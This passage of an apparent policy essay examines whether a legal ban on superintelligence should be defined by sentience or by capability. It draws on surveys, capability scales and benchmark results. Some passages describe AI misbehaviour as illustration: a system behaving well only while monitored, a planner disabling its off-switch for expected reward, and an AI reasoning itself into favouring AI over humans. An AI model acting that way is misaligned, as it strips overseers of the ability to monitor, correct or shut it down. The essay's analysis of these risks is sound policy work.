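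Sentience is even harder to establish than consciousness, because a system might be conscious without feeling anything good or bad. *From cacophony to hierarchy* (2026) cites a 2024 catalogue by Campero that extends the indicators to pleasant and unpleasant experience. But the catalogue relies on computational indicators, so the dispute over functionalism applies to it too.

Asking a language model whether it is conscious doesn't settle the question either, because models learn from text by people who describe themselves as conscious and may repeat those descriptions. Astral Codex Ten's *The New AI Consciousness Paper* discusses an experiment in which researchers used a kind of lie detector on models' internal workings. The results suggested that models were sincere when they said they were conscious and lying when they denied it. The post expresses doubt that this settles much, since the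 models might have copied that pattern from human writing too.

A published list of indicators would also help anyone who wanted to avoid a sentience-based ban. For example, engineers could remove the shared workspace while keeping as much of the system's ability as possible.

### Four invented systems

A ban based on sentience might cover any sentient AI, or only AI that is both sentient and highly capable. The table applies both versions, and a capability-based ban, to four invented systems. The table treats what each system feels as known, although no real court would know this.

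| Invented system | Ban on AI that far outperforms experts at nearly all cognitive tasks | Ban on sentient AI | Ban on AI that is both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capable and sentient: a system that outperforms every scientist and strategist, and suffers when people interrupt it | Prohibited | Prohibited | Prohibited |
| Capable, not sentient: a system with the same abilities that feels nothing | Prohibited | Allowed | Allowed |
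| Sentient, not capable: a robot pet that feels pain and can fetch slippers | Allowed | Prohibited | Allowed |
| Neither: a spam filter | Allowed | Allowed | Allowed |

An unfeeling system that can do science and plan strategy is the most serious failure case, because it could do everything a sentient one could. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025), a survey of AI dangers, makes this point about situational awareness, a system's ability to recognise facts about itself and its circumstances. An unconscious system could detect when people were monitoring it, behave well until they stopped, and then behave differently. Researchers can study that ability by watching what the system does, without deciding whether it is conscious.

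A ban that covers the robot pet is over-inclusive. The pet threatens no one, so banning it would not make people safer. A lawmaker might still want to stop companies from making pets that feel pain, but the purpose would be to protect the pets.

If Missouri adopted both its declaration and a sentience-based ban, no AI system could break the ban, because state law would declare all AI systems non-sentient.

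### Whether danger requires feeling

Leaving unfeeling machines out of a ban would do little harm if they could not be dangerous on their own. Searle, who devised the Chinese room argument, took roughly the view that they could not, as Olle Häggström recounts in discussing Searle's 2014 position on the Oxford University Press blog. Searle thought that people might program robots to kill, but that superintelligent computers would not set out to destroy humanity by themselves, because "the machinery has no beliefs, desires and motivations". He accepted that a computer could fly an aeroplane or win at chess without being conscious, but he thought that malice had to be real and that real malice required consciousness.

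Searle may be right about malice, but a system can cause harm without it. A chess program beats its opponents without wanting to humiliate them. If an unfeeling system took over a power grid because its calculations favoured doing so, its lack of malice would not help the people left without electricity.

His argument does show how a sentience-based definition could affect the politics of a ban. People who doubt that machines can be conscious would have a reason to dismiss the danger. Some critics already group AGI, superintelligence and artificial consciousness together. *Measuring the Machine* (2026) describes the lines between the three as "fluid", and criticizes advocates of AGI for treating artificial consciousness, along with superintelligence, as imminent. Many members of the public think that some AI systems are already sentient, so they might conclude that a ban on sentient AI applied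 to existing chatbots. A capability-based definition lets all these people discuss the same danger without first agreeing about consciousness.

A simple planning program can act to keep itself running through arithmetic alone. This contradicts the related claim that only a being that feels would do so. The claim seems natural because people avoid death partly out of fear, which suggests that a machine without fear would let its operators switch it off.

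Suppose a program has to deliver 1,000 parcels and picks the plan with the highest expected number of deliveries. There is a 20% chance that its operators will switch it off before it starts. If it leaves the switch alone, the expected number is 0.8 × 1,000 = 800. If it first disables the switch, and this takes enough time that it makes 10 fewer deliveries, the expected number is 990. The program therefore disables the switch, even though it has nothing resembling fear.

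The designers could change this result by taking 500 points off any plan that interfered with the switch. Such a plan would then score 490, and the program would leave the switch alone. *Why They Disagree* (2025), which maps speakers' arguments about AI risk, records one speaker's view that self-preservation in AGI depends on design. That is a fair correction to the claim that every advanced system must resist shutdown. It does not support a sentience-based definition, because the program's resistance depends on how it scores its plans. Sentience would not guarantee resistance either, since a machine that suffered constantly might welcome being switched off.

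*Qualiaphobic artificial neural networks (and why to build them)* (2026) makes a better case for linking consciousness to danger, and recommends building AI that is provably non-conscious. The paper considers an AI system that regards itself as a "utility monster", a being that gains so much more happiness from resources than anyone else that maximising total happiness would mean giving it everything. Without malfunctioning, such a system might conclude from a moral principle people had taught it that it was right to favour AI over humans, even to the point of killing everyone. The paper argues that a system with good reason to think itself non-conscious would be more likely to comply with people.

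The danger comes from what the system, or the company that runs it, concludes about its consciousness. An unfeeling system trained on human writing could reach the same conclusion and act on it, and a ban on sentient AI would not cover it. The argument better supports a design rule requiring developers to make powerful systems provably non-conscious. Even then, the proof would have to satisfy people who hold different theories of consciousness.

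### Reasons to keep sentience in view

The possibility that AI systems could suffer is serious in its own right. In 2021 the philosopher Thomas Metzinger proposed a global moratorium until 2050 on research that aims to create artificial consciousness or knowingly risks doing so. He feared an explosion of artificial suffering, because software is easy to copy, so one suffering system could become millions before anyone understood what they had made.

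*AI Consciousness and Public Perceptions* (2024) raises a similar worry. It compares four futures, which differ in whether AI is conscious and whether society believes it is. It rates AI suffering as the most significant risk, and finds that risk greatest where AI is conscious but people largely fail to recognise it. If a conscious system ever appeared, Missouri's declaration would write that failure into law. The chance of this may not be negligible, as Rost cites a survey of 582 AI researchers whose median estimate was a 25 to 30% chance that AI systems will have some form of inner experience within a decade.

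Enforcing a ban on superintelligence could cause harm. If a court ordered a company to delete an illegal system that was sentient, deletion might be something like killing it. This is a strong reason to care about sentience, but it does little to justify putting sentience in the definition. If a ban covered only systems that were both highly capable and sentient, courts enforcing it would order the deletion only of systems that could suffer.

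The usual reply is that lawmakers should deal with welfare in separate provisions. This seems right for Metzinger's proposal. His moratorium concerns any system that might be conscious, including the robot pet, while a ban on superintelligence concerns systems that might be dangerous, whether or not they feel anything. Merging the two would leave out some of the systems each is meant to cover.

British law already regulates the danger an animal poses separately from its welfare. A private tiger owner needs a licence under the Dangerous Wild Animals Act because the tiger could kill someone, and has duties under the Animal Welfare Act because the tiger can suffer. The licence requirement doesn't depend on proof that the tiger suffers. A guinea pig's owner has the welfare duties but doesn't need the licence.

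Separate rules can also handle uncertainty differently. *When Should We Protect AI?* (2026) proposes grouping indicators of consciousness and some other indicators into five dimensions relevant to welfare. Each dimension would lead to particular duties to protect the system, which would grow as the evidence became stronger. A developer might have to take a few inexpensive precautions when the evidence is weak and accept real restrictions when it is strong. A ban is harder to adjust to the strength of the evidence because a system is either legal or illegal.

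Keeping safety rules separate from welfare rules does not remove every conflict. Suppose a safety regulator orders a company to destroy a dangerous system within an hour, while a welfare law requires an independent review before anyone deletes a system that might be sentient. The company could shut the system down and keep a stored copy until the review was over. But someone could steal the copy and start it again, so the regulator might insist on deletion. Legislators would have to say in advance which duty takes priority, even if the definition of superintelligence included sentience.

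## What surveys show about how people understand the words

Since 2021 the Sentience Institute, a US research group, has surveyed Americans for its Artificial Intelligence, Morality, and Sentience (AIMS) survey. Anthis, Pauketat, Ladak and Manoli (2024) reported on one round from 2021 and two from 2023, with 3,500 responses in total from nationally representative samples. Respondents read a definition of sentience and then answered whether any existing AI was sentient. In 2023, 18.8% said yes, 42.2% said no and 39.0% were not sure.

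The answers barely changed over the next year. In *Prolific Data May Misestimate Some AI Attitudes*, Pauketat, Ladak and Anthis (2026) report that of 1,099 US adults who answered in late 2024, 17% thought sentient AI existed, 45% thought it did not and 38% were unsure. *2025 End of Year Summary* (Pauketat, 2026) says the institute ran another round in 2025 but gives no results from it.

### Two bans with similar support

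The second survey of 2023, a supplement to the main one, asked separate questions about banning sentient AI and banning smarter-than-human AI. *AI policy insights from the AIMS survey* lists the results alongside those for other proposed bans.

| Proposal | Support |
|---|---|
| Global ban on developing sentience in AIs | 70% |
| Ban on developing artificial general intelligence that is smarter than humans | 63% |
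| Global ban on data centres large enough to train smarter-than-human AI | 64% |
| Global ban on developing AI-enhanced humans | 71% |
| Global ban on developing robot-human hybrids | 72% |

The second proposal refers to artificial general intelligence, but the words "smarter than humans" bring it closer to a ban on superintelligence. The wording does not require the AI to be smarter by a large margin.

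These totals do not show how many people would support one ban and oppose the other. If everyone answered both questions, between 33% (70 + 63 − 100) and 63% supported both bans. At the minimum, 37% would support banning only sentient AI and 30% only smarter-than-human AI, so most people would be treating the two differently. At the maximum, 93% would be giving the same answer to both questions. To show which is closer to the truth, the researchers would have to publish how each person's two answers compared.

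The seven-point gap between the two bans is also too small to show that Americans fear sentience more than intelligence. In the main survey of the same year, support for a ban on sentient AI was 61.5%, eight points lower than in the supplement. Some people also seem to agree with whatever statement they read. In the supplement, 71% supported regulation that slows AI development, but 37% opposed it when asked about opposition, a total of 108%.

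Support for banning sentient AI seems to have lasted, at 58% in 2021 and 66% in 2024. These figures leave out people who chose "no opinion", so the share of all adults who want a ban is lower.

Americans also expect sentient AI, general intelligence and superintelligence to arrive at about the same time, within two to five years. They may still distinguish between the three, but a voter who expects them together has little reason to ask which one a ban covers.

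### How conscious people think ChatGPT is

A different way of asking produced much higher figures. Colombatto and Fleming (2024), in *Folk psychological attributions of consciousness to large language models*, asked 300 US residents to rate whether ChatGPT could have subjective experience, on a scale from 1 (clearly not) to 100 (clearly yes). Two-thirds chose a number above 1, and people who used ChatGPT more often tended to give higher scores.

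Colombatto said in University of Waterloo's *AI conscious most people say yes* that "for most of the general public, AI consciousness is already a reality". This overstates the result, because the two-thirds of respondents who attributed some consciousness to AI include anyone who chose 2 out of 100. Sentience Institute's *Public opinion on AI safety* reports that only 10% of Americans said in 2023 that ChatGPT was sentient. The wording may explain part of the gap, since consciousness is broader than sentience. The scale probably matters more, because only one of its 100 points meant "no" and even slight doubt would lead someone to choose another. Live Science's *Most ChatGPT users think AI models have 'conscious experiences'* reports that the researchers acknowledged that the public does not understand phenomenal consciousness, the technical term for subjective experience, as a neuroscientist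 would.

In a larger follow-up, *The influence of mental state attributions on trust in large language models*, Colombatto, Birch and Fleming (2025) put the same question to 410 US adults in the summer of 2024. Of these, 43% chose 1 and 57% chose a higher number, but the median was only 6, so at least half the participants thought ChatGPT was certainly or almost certainly not conscious. *Do People Think ChatGPT Is Conscious?* reports that 74% of 1,736 people in Poland attributed at least minimal consciousness to ChatGPT on the same scale, but this figure also includes very low scores.

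The follow-up also contains the best evidence that people can distinguish capability from feeling. Participants rated how capable ChatGPT was of ten things related to intelligence, such as planning and reasoning, and ten related to experience, such as fear and pleasure. Ratings averaged 59 out of 100 for intelligence and 12 for experience.

The distinction also showed in people's behavior. Participants guessed which of two countries had the larger or smaller population, saw an answer they believed came from ChatGPT, and could then change their own. Those who rated its intelligence highly switched to its answer much more often, while those who thought it had more experience switched slightly less often. A separate survey described in *AI models as consciousness attributors* also supports the distinction, since a chatbot's displays of emotion and self-reflection had more effect than its apparent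 knowledge on how conscious people thought it was.

Colombatto and colleagues' results may not apply to superintelligence. Many participants had used ChatGPT and could draw on that experience, but nobody has used a superintelligence, so people may rely more on films and news stories to imagine one. The study also recruited through Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in studies. When the Sentience Institute ran its 2024 survey on Prolific as well as with its usual sample, 11% of Prolific participants thought sentient AI existed, compared with 17% of the usual sample. Support for banning sentient AI was also nine percentage points lower among Prolific participants. Studies that use Prolific may therefore overstate public scepticism about machine feelings.

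### What the 64% in the Future of Life Institute's poll agreed to

Campaigners for a ban on superintelligence have cited a poll that asked about capability. In *Prominent Scientists, Faith Leaders, Policymakers and Artists Call for a Prohibition*, a press release for a public statement backing such a ban, Hardin (2026) says that 64% of Americans think superintelligence should wait for scientific agreement that it is safe and controllable. The figure comes from Bryson Gillette's *Opinions on Advanced AI Development* (2025), a poll of 2,000 US adults with a margin of error of 2.2 percentage points. The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on the risks of advanced AI, published the poll in October 2025 and organised the statement.

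The 64% combines two answers. Transformer's *Meghan Markle, Steve Bannon and Pope’s AI advisor call for superintelligence ban* reports that 30% thought the technology should never be developed, while 34% would allow it once someone had confirmed that it could be controlled and made safe. Almost half of the 64% therefore rejected the technology regardless of any scientific consensus.

The pollsters also used the term "Superhuman AI" instead of "superintelligence", and told respondents it meant systems that "significantly exceed the best human performance across virtually all cognitive tasks". This definition is close to Bostrom's in that it is based on capability, and it does not mention awareness or feeling. The press release defines superintelligence more loosely, as AI "capable of outperforming all humans at most cognitive tasks". A system that narrowly beat everyone at 60% of cognitive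 tasks and did badly at the rest would meet the press release's definition but not the poll's. Some people who wanted to delay systems that meet the poll's definition might accept one that meets only the press release's.

Respondents also read a longer description, which could have influenced their answers. It gave examples of what superhuman AI could do, such as making discoveries beyond any human researcher, outmanoeuvring human organisations and improving itself. It said that many AI researchers thought it could follow expert-level AI within months or even weeks. It ended by saying that supporters expected "enormous benefits" and critics warned of "extreme risks". The examples make an abstract idea easier to picture, but they might also alarm someone who would have been unconcerned by "AI that is better than people at most things". The promised benefits could have reassured others.

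The same respondents also answered questions about "Expert-level AI", which would match skilled professionals across a wide range of tasks and is therefore close to AGI. Future of Life Institute's *The U.S. Public Wants Regulation (or Prohibition) of Expert‑Level and Superhuman AI* (2025) reports that 17% thought nobody should ever develop it and 40% wanted development to wait until it was proven safe. The share who said "never" was 13 points higher for superhuman AI. This suggests that people noticed the difference between matching experts and far exceeding them, although the descriptions may explain part of the gap, since the one for expert-level AI warned only of "significant risks".

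Wording may have shifted answers to a related question by 7 to 10 percentage points. In 2023 Rethink Priorities estimated that 51% of Americans supported a pause on AI research, compared with 58 to 61% in YouGov polls. Rethink Priorities thought its more neutral wording might explain the difference. A shift of that size would lower the Future of Life Institute's figure to between 54 and 57%, still a majority, but nobody knows whether the institute's description had a similar effect.

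Max Tegmark, the institute's president, claimed more than the poll showed when he said that 95% of Americans "don't want a race to superintelligence". The poll found that 5% wanted companies to develop the technology as quickly as possible. The other 95% include undecided people and about 11% who were content to leave development to normal business processes.

Opposition to superhuman AI in this poll does not seem to depend on a belief that AI has feelings. Bryson Gillette tested people on 16 items about what AI can already do. One asked whether AI can experience genuine emotions, and "no" was counted as the right answer. Of those who scored highest on the test, 72% thought superhuman AI should wait or never be built, compared with 49% of those who scored lowest. This is only indirect evidence, because the other 15 items were not about emotions.

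### An experiment that varied sentience

A more direct test would be to give some people a definition of superintelligence that includes feeling and others one without it, and compare their support for a ban. *Mental Models of Autonomy and Sentience Shape Reactions to AI* (Pauketat, Shank and colleagues, 2025) reports a similar experiment that varied the description of an imaginary office assistant called Corion instead of the definition of superintelligence.

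In one survey, 100 Americans ranked the capacities they associated with sentience. Pain, pleasure and moods were central, but free will, self-awareness and human-like intelligence also appeared. Many people's idea of sentience therefore includes some capability. If a legislator wrote "sentient AI" to mean AI that can suffer, voters could take it to mean AI that thinks like a person.

The researchers then ran four experiments with 2,702 people. In the first, some participants read about a Corion that could act independently. It turned itself on when a breeze cooled the room, for example, and decided to read about wind instead of doing its calculations. Others read that Corion could do nothing until someone switched it on. Neither description mentioned feelings, but people who read about the independent Corion rated it about 30 points higher for sentience on a 100-point scale. The second experiment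 varied feeling instead, and in one version Corion took intense pleasure in the breeze. People who read that version rated Corion about 37 points higher for autonomy, although the description didn't mention any ability to act independently.

In the other two experiments, everyone read about both autonomy and sentience, and people mostly judged them separately. They could accept that Corion was autonomous but had no feelings, or that it had feelings but no autonomy. Describing it as sentient still made it seem more autonomous, but far less than describing it as autonomous did. People apparently fill in whatever a description leaves out. If they do this with superintelligence, a definition that omits consciousness may leave many readers imagining a conscious machine, and adding "whether or not the system is conscious" could prevent much of that confusion.

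Whether the confusion affects policy is less clear. Pauketat and colleagues also measured support for bans on advanced AI, including a ban on AI-enhanced humans. Describing Corion as sentient raised support in the second experiment, lowered it slightly in the third, and made no difference in the fourth, the largest. The researchers suggest that public debate had changed after ChatGPT appeared, or that explicitly separating sentience from autonomy clashed with what people already believed. Describing Corion as autonomous made AI seem more harmful every time but never changed support for bans.

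Even if the effect had been consistent, it would only have been an effect on questionnaire answers. All these surveys measure what people believe, or what they support under a particular wording. None recorded how citizens or legislators voted, so they cannot show that confusion about sentience has changed a vote or a law. The sponsor of Oklahoma's personhood bill mentioned such confusion, but his remark does not show that the confusion affected anyone's vote. A researcher could investigate this by asking legislators, shortly before they vote on a bill, what they think its central term means.

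## Scales that try to measure general capability

A legislator who defines superintelligence purely by capability also has to say how to measure that capability. Public claims about AGI often leave this out. After the release of GPT-6 Astra in September 2026, OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, spoke of "the AGI era", and Jensen Huang, chief executive of the chipmaker NVIDIA, said that "AGI has arrived". AGI Society's *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026) observes that neither man specified a definition or a test.

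Two groups of researchers had already tried to turn "as capable as a human" into something people could check. Google DeepMind published a scale of levels in 2023, and a group led by Dan Hendrycks of the Center for AI Safety, a US non-profit, published a percentage score in October 2025.

### Google DeepMind's levels of AGI

*Position: Levels of AGI* (Morris, Sohl-Dickstein and colleagues, 2023) compares nine existing definitions of AGI and then proposes a grid for classifying systems. The grid rates a system's performance by the share of people the system outperforms. It also classes the system as narrow if it handles a clearly scoped task, or general if it handles a wide range of non-physical tasks, including learning new skills.

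| Level | Performance | Narrow example | General example in 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Emerging | Equal to or somewhat better than an unskilled person | Simple rule-based programs | ChatGPT |
| 2. Competent | At least the 50th percentile of skilled adults | Siri | None |
| 3. Expert | At least the 90th percentile | Grammarly | None |
| 4. Exceptional | At least the 99th percentile | Deep Blue, the chess computer | None |
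| 5. Superhuman | Better than all humans | AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins | None (this would be superintelligence) |

"Skilled adults" are people who have the skill in question, so a test of English writing compares the system only with people fluent in English. A general system reaches a level when it performs that well on most cognitive tasks. In 2023 ChatGPT wrote short essays at the Competent level but was at the Emerging level in mathematics and most other tasks, so its overall rating was Emerging.

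Superintelligence is the top level for general systems on the DeepMind scale. Bostrom's definition requires a system to exceed humans "greatly", but DeepMind's sets no margin, so a machine slightly better than the best human at each of a wide range of tasks would qualify. DeepMind's definition is clearer about which humans count, because the machine has to outperform all of them.

Morris and colleagues judge a system by what it can accomplish, regardless of how. They conclude that AGI need not think as people do, be conscious or be sentient. They reject Searle's "strong AI", a computer that literally has a mind, as a working definition because scientists have no agreed way to detect consciousness in a machine. The paper allows that measures of a system's inner workings could become relevant to future definitions if researchers get better at interpreting those workings.

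Another of the paper's principles is that a system counts as AGI once it can do the required tasks, even if nobody has released it. Regulators could therefore classify a model while it is still in the laboratory, without waiting to see how many jobs it replaces.

However, the paper doesn't include a test. Morris and colleagues don't list the tasks for judging whether a system is general, and they decline to set the proportion it must pass, predicting only that this will be "a very high percentage" but probably below 100. Two laboratories could therefore agree on every result and still assign the same model to different levels. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026), which audits ways of settling claims about AGI, adds that the framework has no fixed procedure for revising its levels or tests. An AI company also wrote the framework, so a statute that adopted the levels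 would have to put someone else in charge of updating them.

The split between narrow and general systems is also a problem, because a system that was excellent at law, medicine and accounting but could do nothing else would not fit well in either category. *Defining AI Agents* (2026) recounts this objection from Atoosa Kasirzadeh and Iason Gabriel, who proposed five levels of generality instead. They wrote *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance* (2025) with policy in mind.

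### Ten domains and one percentage

*A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) defines AGI as AI that matches or exceeds the "cognitive versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult". It divides those abilities into ten domains and lists tasks to test them. The domains are based on Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory, a map of human abilities that psychologists developed by studying which test results tend to go together. Each domain is worth 10% of the total score, and a score of 100% means AGI.

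| Domain | What it covers | GPT-4 (2023) | GPT-5 (2025) |
|---|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | Common sense, science, history, culture | 8% | 9% |
| Reading and writing | Understanding and producing text | 6% | 10% |
| Mathematics | From arithmetic to calculus | 4% | 10% |
| On-the-spot reasoning | Solving unfamiliar problems | 0% | 7% |
| Working memory | Holding and using information in the moment | 2% | 4% |
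| Long-term memory storage | Retaining new information | 0% | 0% |
| Long-term memory retrieval | Recalling things fluently without inventing them | 4% | 4% |
| Visual processing | Interpreting and producing images | 0% | 4% |
| Auditory processing | Interpreting and producing sound | 0% | 6% |
| Speed | Doing simple tasks quickly | 3% | 3% |
| **Total** | | **27%** | **57%** |

GPT-5's ten domain scores add up to 57 (9 + 10 + 10 + 7 + 4 + 0 + 4 + 4 + 6 + 3). Each domain score is also a sum. Mathematics has five branches worth 2% each, and GPT-4 got 2% for arithmetic, 1% each for algebra and probability, and nothing for geometry or calculus.

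The total depends heavily on weighting the ten domains equally. A legislature that cared most about academic ability might give 20% each to knowledge, reading and writing, mathematics, and reasoning, and split the remaining 20% equally among the other six domains. GPT-5 would then earn 18 + 20 + 20 + 14 = 72 points from the first four and 7 from the rest, or 79%. If the legislature instead gave 20% to each of the three memory domains and split the remaining 40% equally among the other seven, the same model would earn 8 + 0 + 8 = 16 points for memory and 28 for everything else, or 44%.

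Adding the domain scores also lets a high score in one domain make up for a low score in another. Multiplying the ten scores and taking the tenth root would give GPT-5 a total of zero, because it scored zero on memory storage. *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI* (2025) uses a range of formulas from lenient to strict, and puts GPT-5 at about 24%.

Hendrycks and colleagues acknowledge both problems. They say that other weights could be reasonable, and that a system that scored 90% but had no long-term memory storage would be severely limited by a form of amnesia. They recommend publishing the scores for all ten domains as well as the total. They also expect people to grade systems by hand and make their own estimates, which is workable in research but would leave much open to dispute in legal cases.

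The score also does not predict how much work an AI system can take over. In October 2025, the month the definition appeared, the Center for AI Safety reported that the best AI agent could fully automate only 2.5% of a set of real computer-based work projects.

For a ban on superintelligence, the more basic limitation is that the scale stops at human level. GPT-5 already scored the full 10% for mathematics in 2025, so a later model that outperformed every mathematician would get the same score. Hendrycks and colleagues define superintelligence separately, in Bostrom's words, and give it no score. Their scale could be used to warn that AI was approaching human level, but not to identify a system that greatly exceeded that level.

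### Where the models of late 2026 stand

The 57% score is now dated. The project site for the definition gives no score for any model after GPT-5, although later models have probably improved on it. In *Do we already have AGI?*, the writer Benjamin Todd expected GPT-5.4, a March 2026 model, to do better, especially on memory, when run inside software that let it work as an agent.

Individual tests are more up to date. FrontierMath is a set of very hard mathematics problems from the research group Epoch AI, and Tier 4 is its hardest part. Epoch AI's *GPT-5.4 set a new record on FrontierMath* reports that GPT-5.4 Pro scored 38% on Tier 4. Six months later GPT-6 Astra scored 98%, which OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* describes as saturating the test, so any further improvement in mathematics would barely register on it.

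Astra did much worse on other tasks. *AGI 怎样才算真的来了？* (吴, 2026), a Chinese article about what would count as AGI arriving, reports scores of 72.6% on operating a computer, 59.3% on complex professional tasks and 41.4% on realistic office workflows. 吴 attributes this to Astra still failing often when a process is long and its goal is vague, though it can approach or surpass people when the rules are clear and the answer can be checked.

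Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026), in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, also see a "growing chasm" between AI's performance on tasks with easily verified answers and on open-ended ones. They asked AI agents to do open-ended research, and expert reviewers rejected the papers. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI, asked models to design new tests of AI, and its staff judged none of the tests useful. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) also reports that models did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. One likely reason for the gap is that developers train models partly by rewarding success, which is easier when a computer can check the answer.

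Todd (2026), in *“Unverifiable” tasks won’t stop AI progress*, replies that AI can be worse at a task without improving slowly at it. He finds rapid progress on almost every kind of task, including those that are hard to check, where he thinks AI is only a couple of years behind. He allows that research taste and creative writing may be improving more slowly than average. The rejected papers and unusable tests are consistent with his view, because they measure the gap at one moment and give little evidence of how fast it is closing. But they suggest that a rule about "nearly all cognitive tasks" would have been hard to apply to the models of late 2026.

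### Uneven ability and "nearly all tasks"

Researchers call this unevenness "jagged" capability, and it also affects very easy tasks. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) tested 18 models on 544 simple questions, such as how many coffee mugs at the front of a picture have no steam rising from them. The five best models got 96 to 98% right on a single attempt. When they had to succeed every time, across repeated attempts and close variants of a question, their average fell to 85.8%. Anyone drafting a definition that refers to "human performance" would have to specify whether one success is enough.

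A threshold such as 95% of tasks means little until a rule fixes the list of tasks and says how to count them. A system might outperform experts at every task with a checkable answer but at only one in five open-ended tasks. On a list of 60 checkable and 40 open-ended tasks, it would beat the experts at 60 + 8 = 68 out of 100. On a list of 20 checkable and 80 open-ended tasks, it would beat them at 20 + 16 = 36. Whoever writes the list can also change the score by counting "legal work" as one task or dividing it into fifty.

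The choice of tasks matters more when a system's capabilities are uneven. A system that was equally good at everything would get the same pass or fail result on almost any sensible list, but an uneven system's result depends on how many of the tasks it does badly are on the list.

An AI system could be dangerous long before it met a definition based on general capability. Morris and colleagues give the example of an AI that acquires strong knowledge of chemical engineering before strong ethical reasoning. Hendrycks and colleagues define "Pandemic AI", which could engineer and produce a new pathogen capable of causing a pandemic, and "Cyberwarfare AI", which could attack power grids or financial systems. They note that such strategically important systems may arrive before AGI. A ban limited to systems that excel at nearly everything would exclude them. That may be acceptable if other laws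 cover them, but a drafter should not assume that every dangerous system will be general.

Google DeepMind has more recently proposed giving each system a profile to account for its uneven capabilities. *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues, 2026) divides cognition into ten faculties, including perception, learning, planning and other executive functions, and social cognition. For each faculty, it proposes calculating the share of a human sample that the system outperforms. A chart of the results could show, for example, that a system is far above most people at reasoning but below average at social cognition, which a single score would hide.

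A legislator would still need to turn the profile into a yes-or-no test. A rule that applied only to systems above the 99th percentile in all ten faculties would have the same loophole as the US Senate bill of 2017, because a developer could deliberately leave a system's social skills weak. Requiring any seven of the ten would close that loophole but would cover more systems that the drafters might be happy to allow.

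### Which humans the machine has to beat

The choice of comparison group can change a result as much as the choice of tasks. A program that reads chest X-rays about as well as a weak radiologist would outperform about 99% of the general population, because hardly any adults can read X-rays, and so it would be rated "Exceptional". Among radiologists it might be at the 20th percentile, which is below "Competent".

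The main scales compare AI systems with different groups of people. Morris and colleagues use adults who have the relevant skill, while Hendrycks and colleagues use a well-educated adult. Burnell and colleagues propose a representative sample of adults with at least an upper secondary education, roughly a US high-school diploma. *The Relativity of AGI* (2026) argues that "human-level" has no well-defined meaning because people differ so much in education, culture and access to tools. This objection seems too strong when applied to a statute, since a legislature can name a comparison group. But the legislature does have to name one, and reasonable people will disagree about which to choose.

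The range is even wider for superintelligence. *From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026), another Google DeepMind paper, compares the machine with whole organisations, describing a system that reliably outperforms tens of thousands of well-coordinated experts who spend ten years on a single problem. A machine that surpassed every living person individually, but not an entire research field, would be a superintelligence on the 2023 scale but not on this one. Shane Legg and Allan Dafoe worked on both papers.

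Genewein and colleagues also limit the imaginary experts to the technology available in 2010, so that better tools do not keep raising the standard. Without that limit, the experts could in theory build a superintelligence and ask it for the answer. The comparison helps readers picture superintelligence, but an inspector could not use it as a test, because nobody can assemble tens of thousands of experts, restrict them to 2010 technology and wait a decade.

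Some measures don't compare models with humans. Epoch AI combines the results of many tests into an index, on which GPT-5 scores 150 and Claude Fable 5, an Anthropic model of June 2026, scores about 162. The index makes it easy to see which model is ahead. A legislature could prohibit anything above 170, but it would have to determine separately what a system at 170 could do and whether that was too much.

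### Tests that wear out

FrontierMath's hardest tier went from difficult to nearly solved in about six months, so a law that relied on it would soon have needed a new test. Researchers can create harder tests. In *FrontierMath Erdős*, Adamczewski and Bloom chose 68 mathematical problems that nobody had solved as of August 2026, and GPT-6 Astra solved two of them. That is a score of only 3%, but on problems that mathematicians had not solved. Because the meaning of a score depends on how hard the questions are, a statute that changed its test would also have to change its pass mark.

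Tests also contain mistakes. In June 2026 Epoch AI corrected 12 of the 48 problems in Tier 4 and removed seven more, according to the changelog for *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)* (2026). A developer close to a legal limit would have good reason to challenge individual questions.

Developers may also have seen the questions in advance. OpenAI paid for FrontierMath and had access to 28 of the 48 problems in Tier 4, with their solutions, while Epoch AI held back the rest. There was no sign that this access helped, since GPT-5.4 Pro solved 25% of the problems OpenAI could see and 55% of those held back. But a company being tested would not normally see the questions beforehand if the test had legal consequences.

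Burnell and colleagues therefore want private questions and independent auditors. This is probably the best protection against training to the test, but developers could not use a secret exam to check in advance whether their models were legal. A regulator could publish sample questions and a description of the abilities it tests, as driving examiners do. It would then have to keep writing new questions, because models might have learned from the samples.

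*AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence* (2026) argues for measuring how quickly a system adapts to new tasks rather than what it can do, because the list of possible tasks is endless. ARC-AGI-3, a test that places AI in unfamiliar environments without instructions, partly measures this. GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% on it in the standard set-up and 99.9% when OpenAI's own software preserved the model's reasoning between requests. An examiner who measures adaptation must therefore still decide what software the system may use.

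Burnell and colleagues would test the whole system, including its built-in tools, because that is what people will use. They acknowledge that a model will therefore seem more intelligent when connected to better software, as a person might with a calculator. To keep the comparison fair, they would give the human participants the same tools.

### Getting an answer before training ends

All these scales require an existing system to test. If a law prohibits building superintelligence, a test of the finished model may show only that its developers have already broken the law. Someone could also steal or copy the model before the regulator acts.

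A developer could instead predict the result using scaling laws, which are observed relationships between the computing power used in training and how well a model performs. Genewein and colleagues describe these laws as highly predictive over a limited range, but note cases where simple versions fail. Regulators would most want reliable predictions for models that are much larger than their predecessors or use a new method, but predictions are least certain for those models.

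Testing a model at intervals during training would reduce the risk. If its scores approached the limit, the developer would have to stop and ask permission to continue. This would work best if abilities grew steadily, but Morris and colleagues warn that progress between levels may be uneven, especially once a system can learn new skills for itself. The regulator would also have to leave a safety margin for improvements made after training. Astra's two scores on ARC-AGI-3 differ by 37 percentage points, and OpenAI got the higher one without retraining the model. Partly because of these difficulties, some drafters limit training compute instead.

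## The 2025 Statement on Superintelligence

The Future of Life Institute released its *Statement on Superintelligence* on 22 October 2025. The statement calls for "a prohibition on the development of superintelligence" but sets no threshold and lists no tasks by which superintelligence could be measured. The call is a single 30-word sentence, most of which concerns when the prohibition should end. Scientists would first have to reach a broad consensus that developers will build superintelligence "safely and controllably", and there would also have to be "strong public buy-in".

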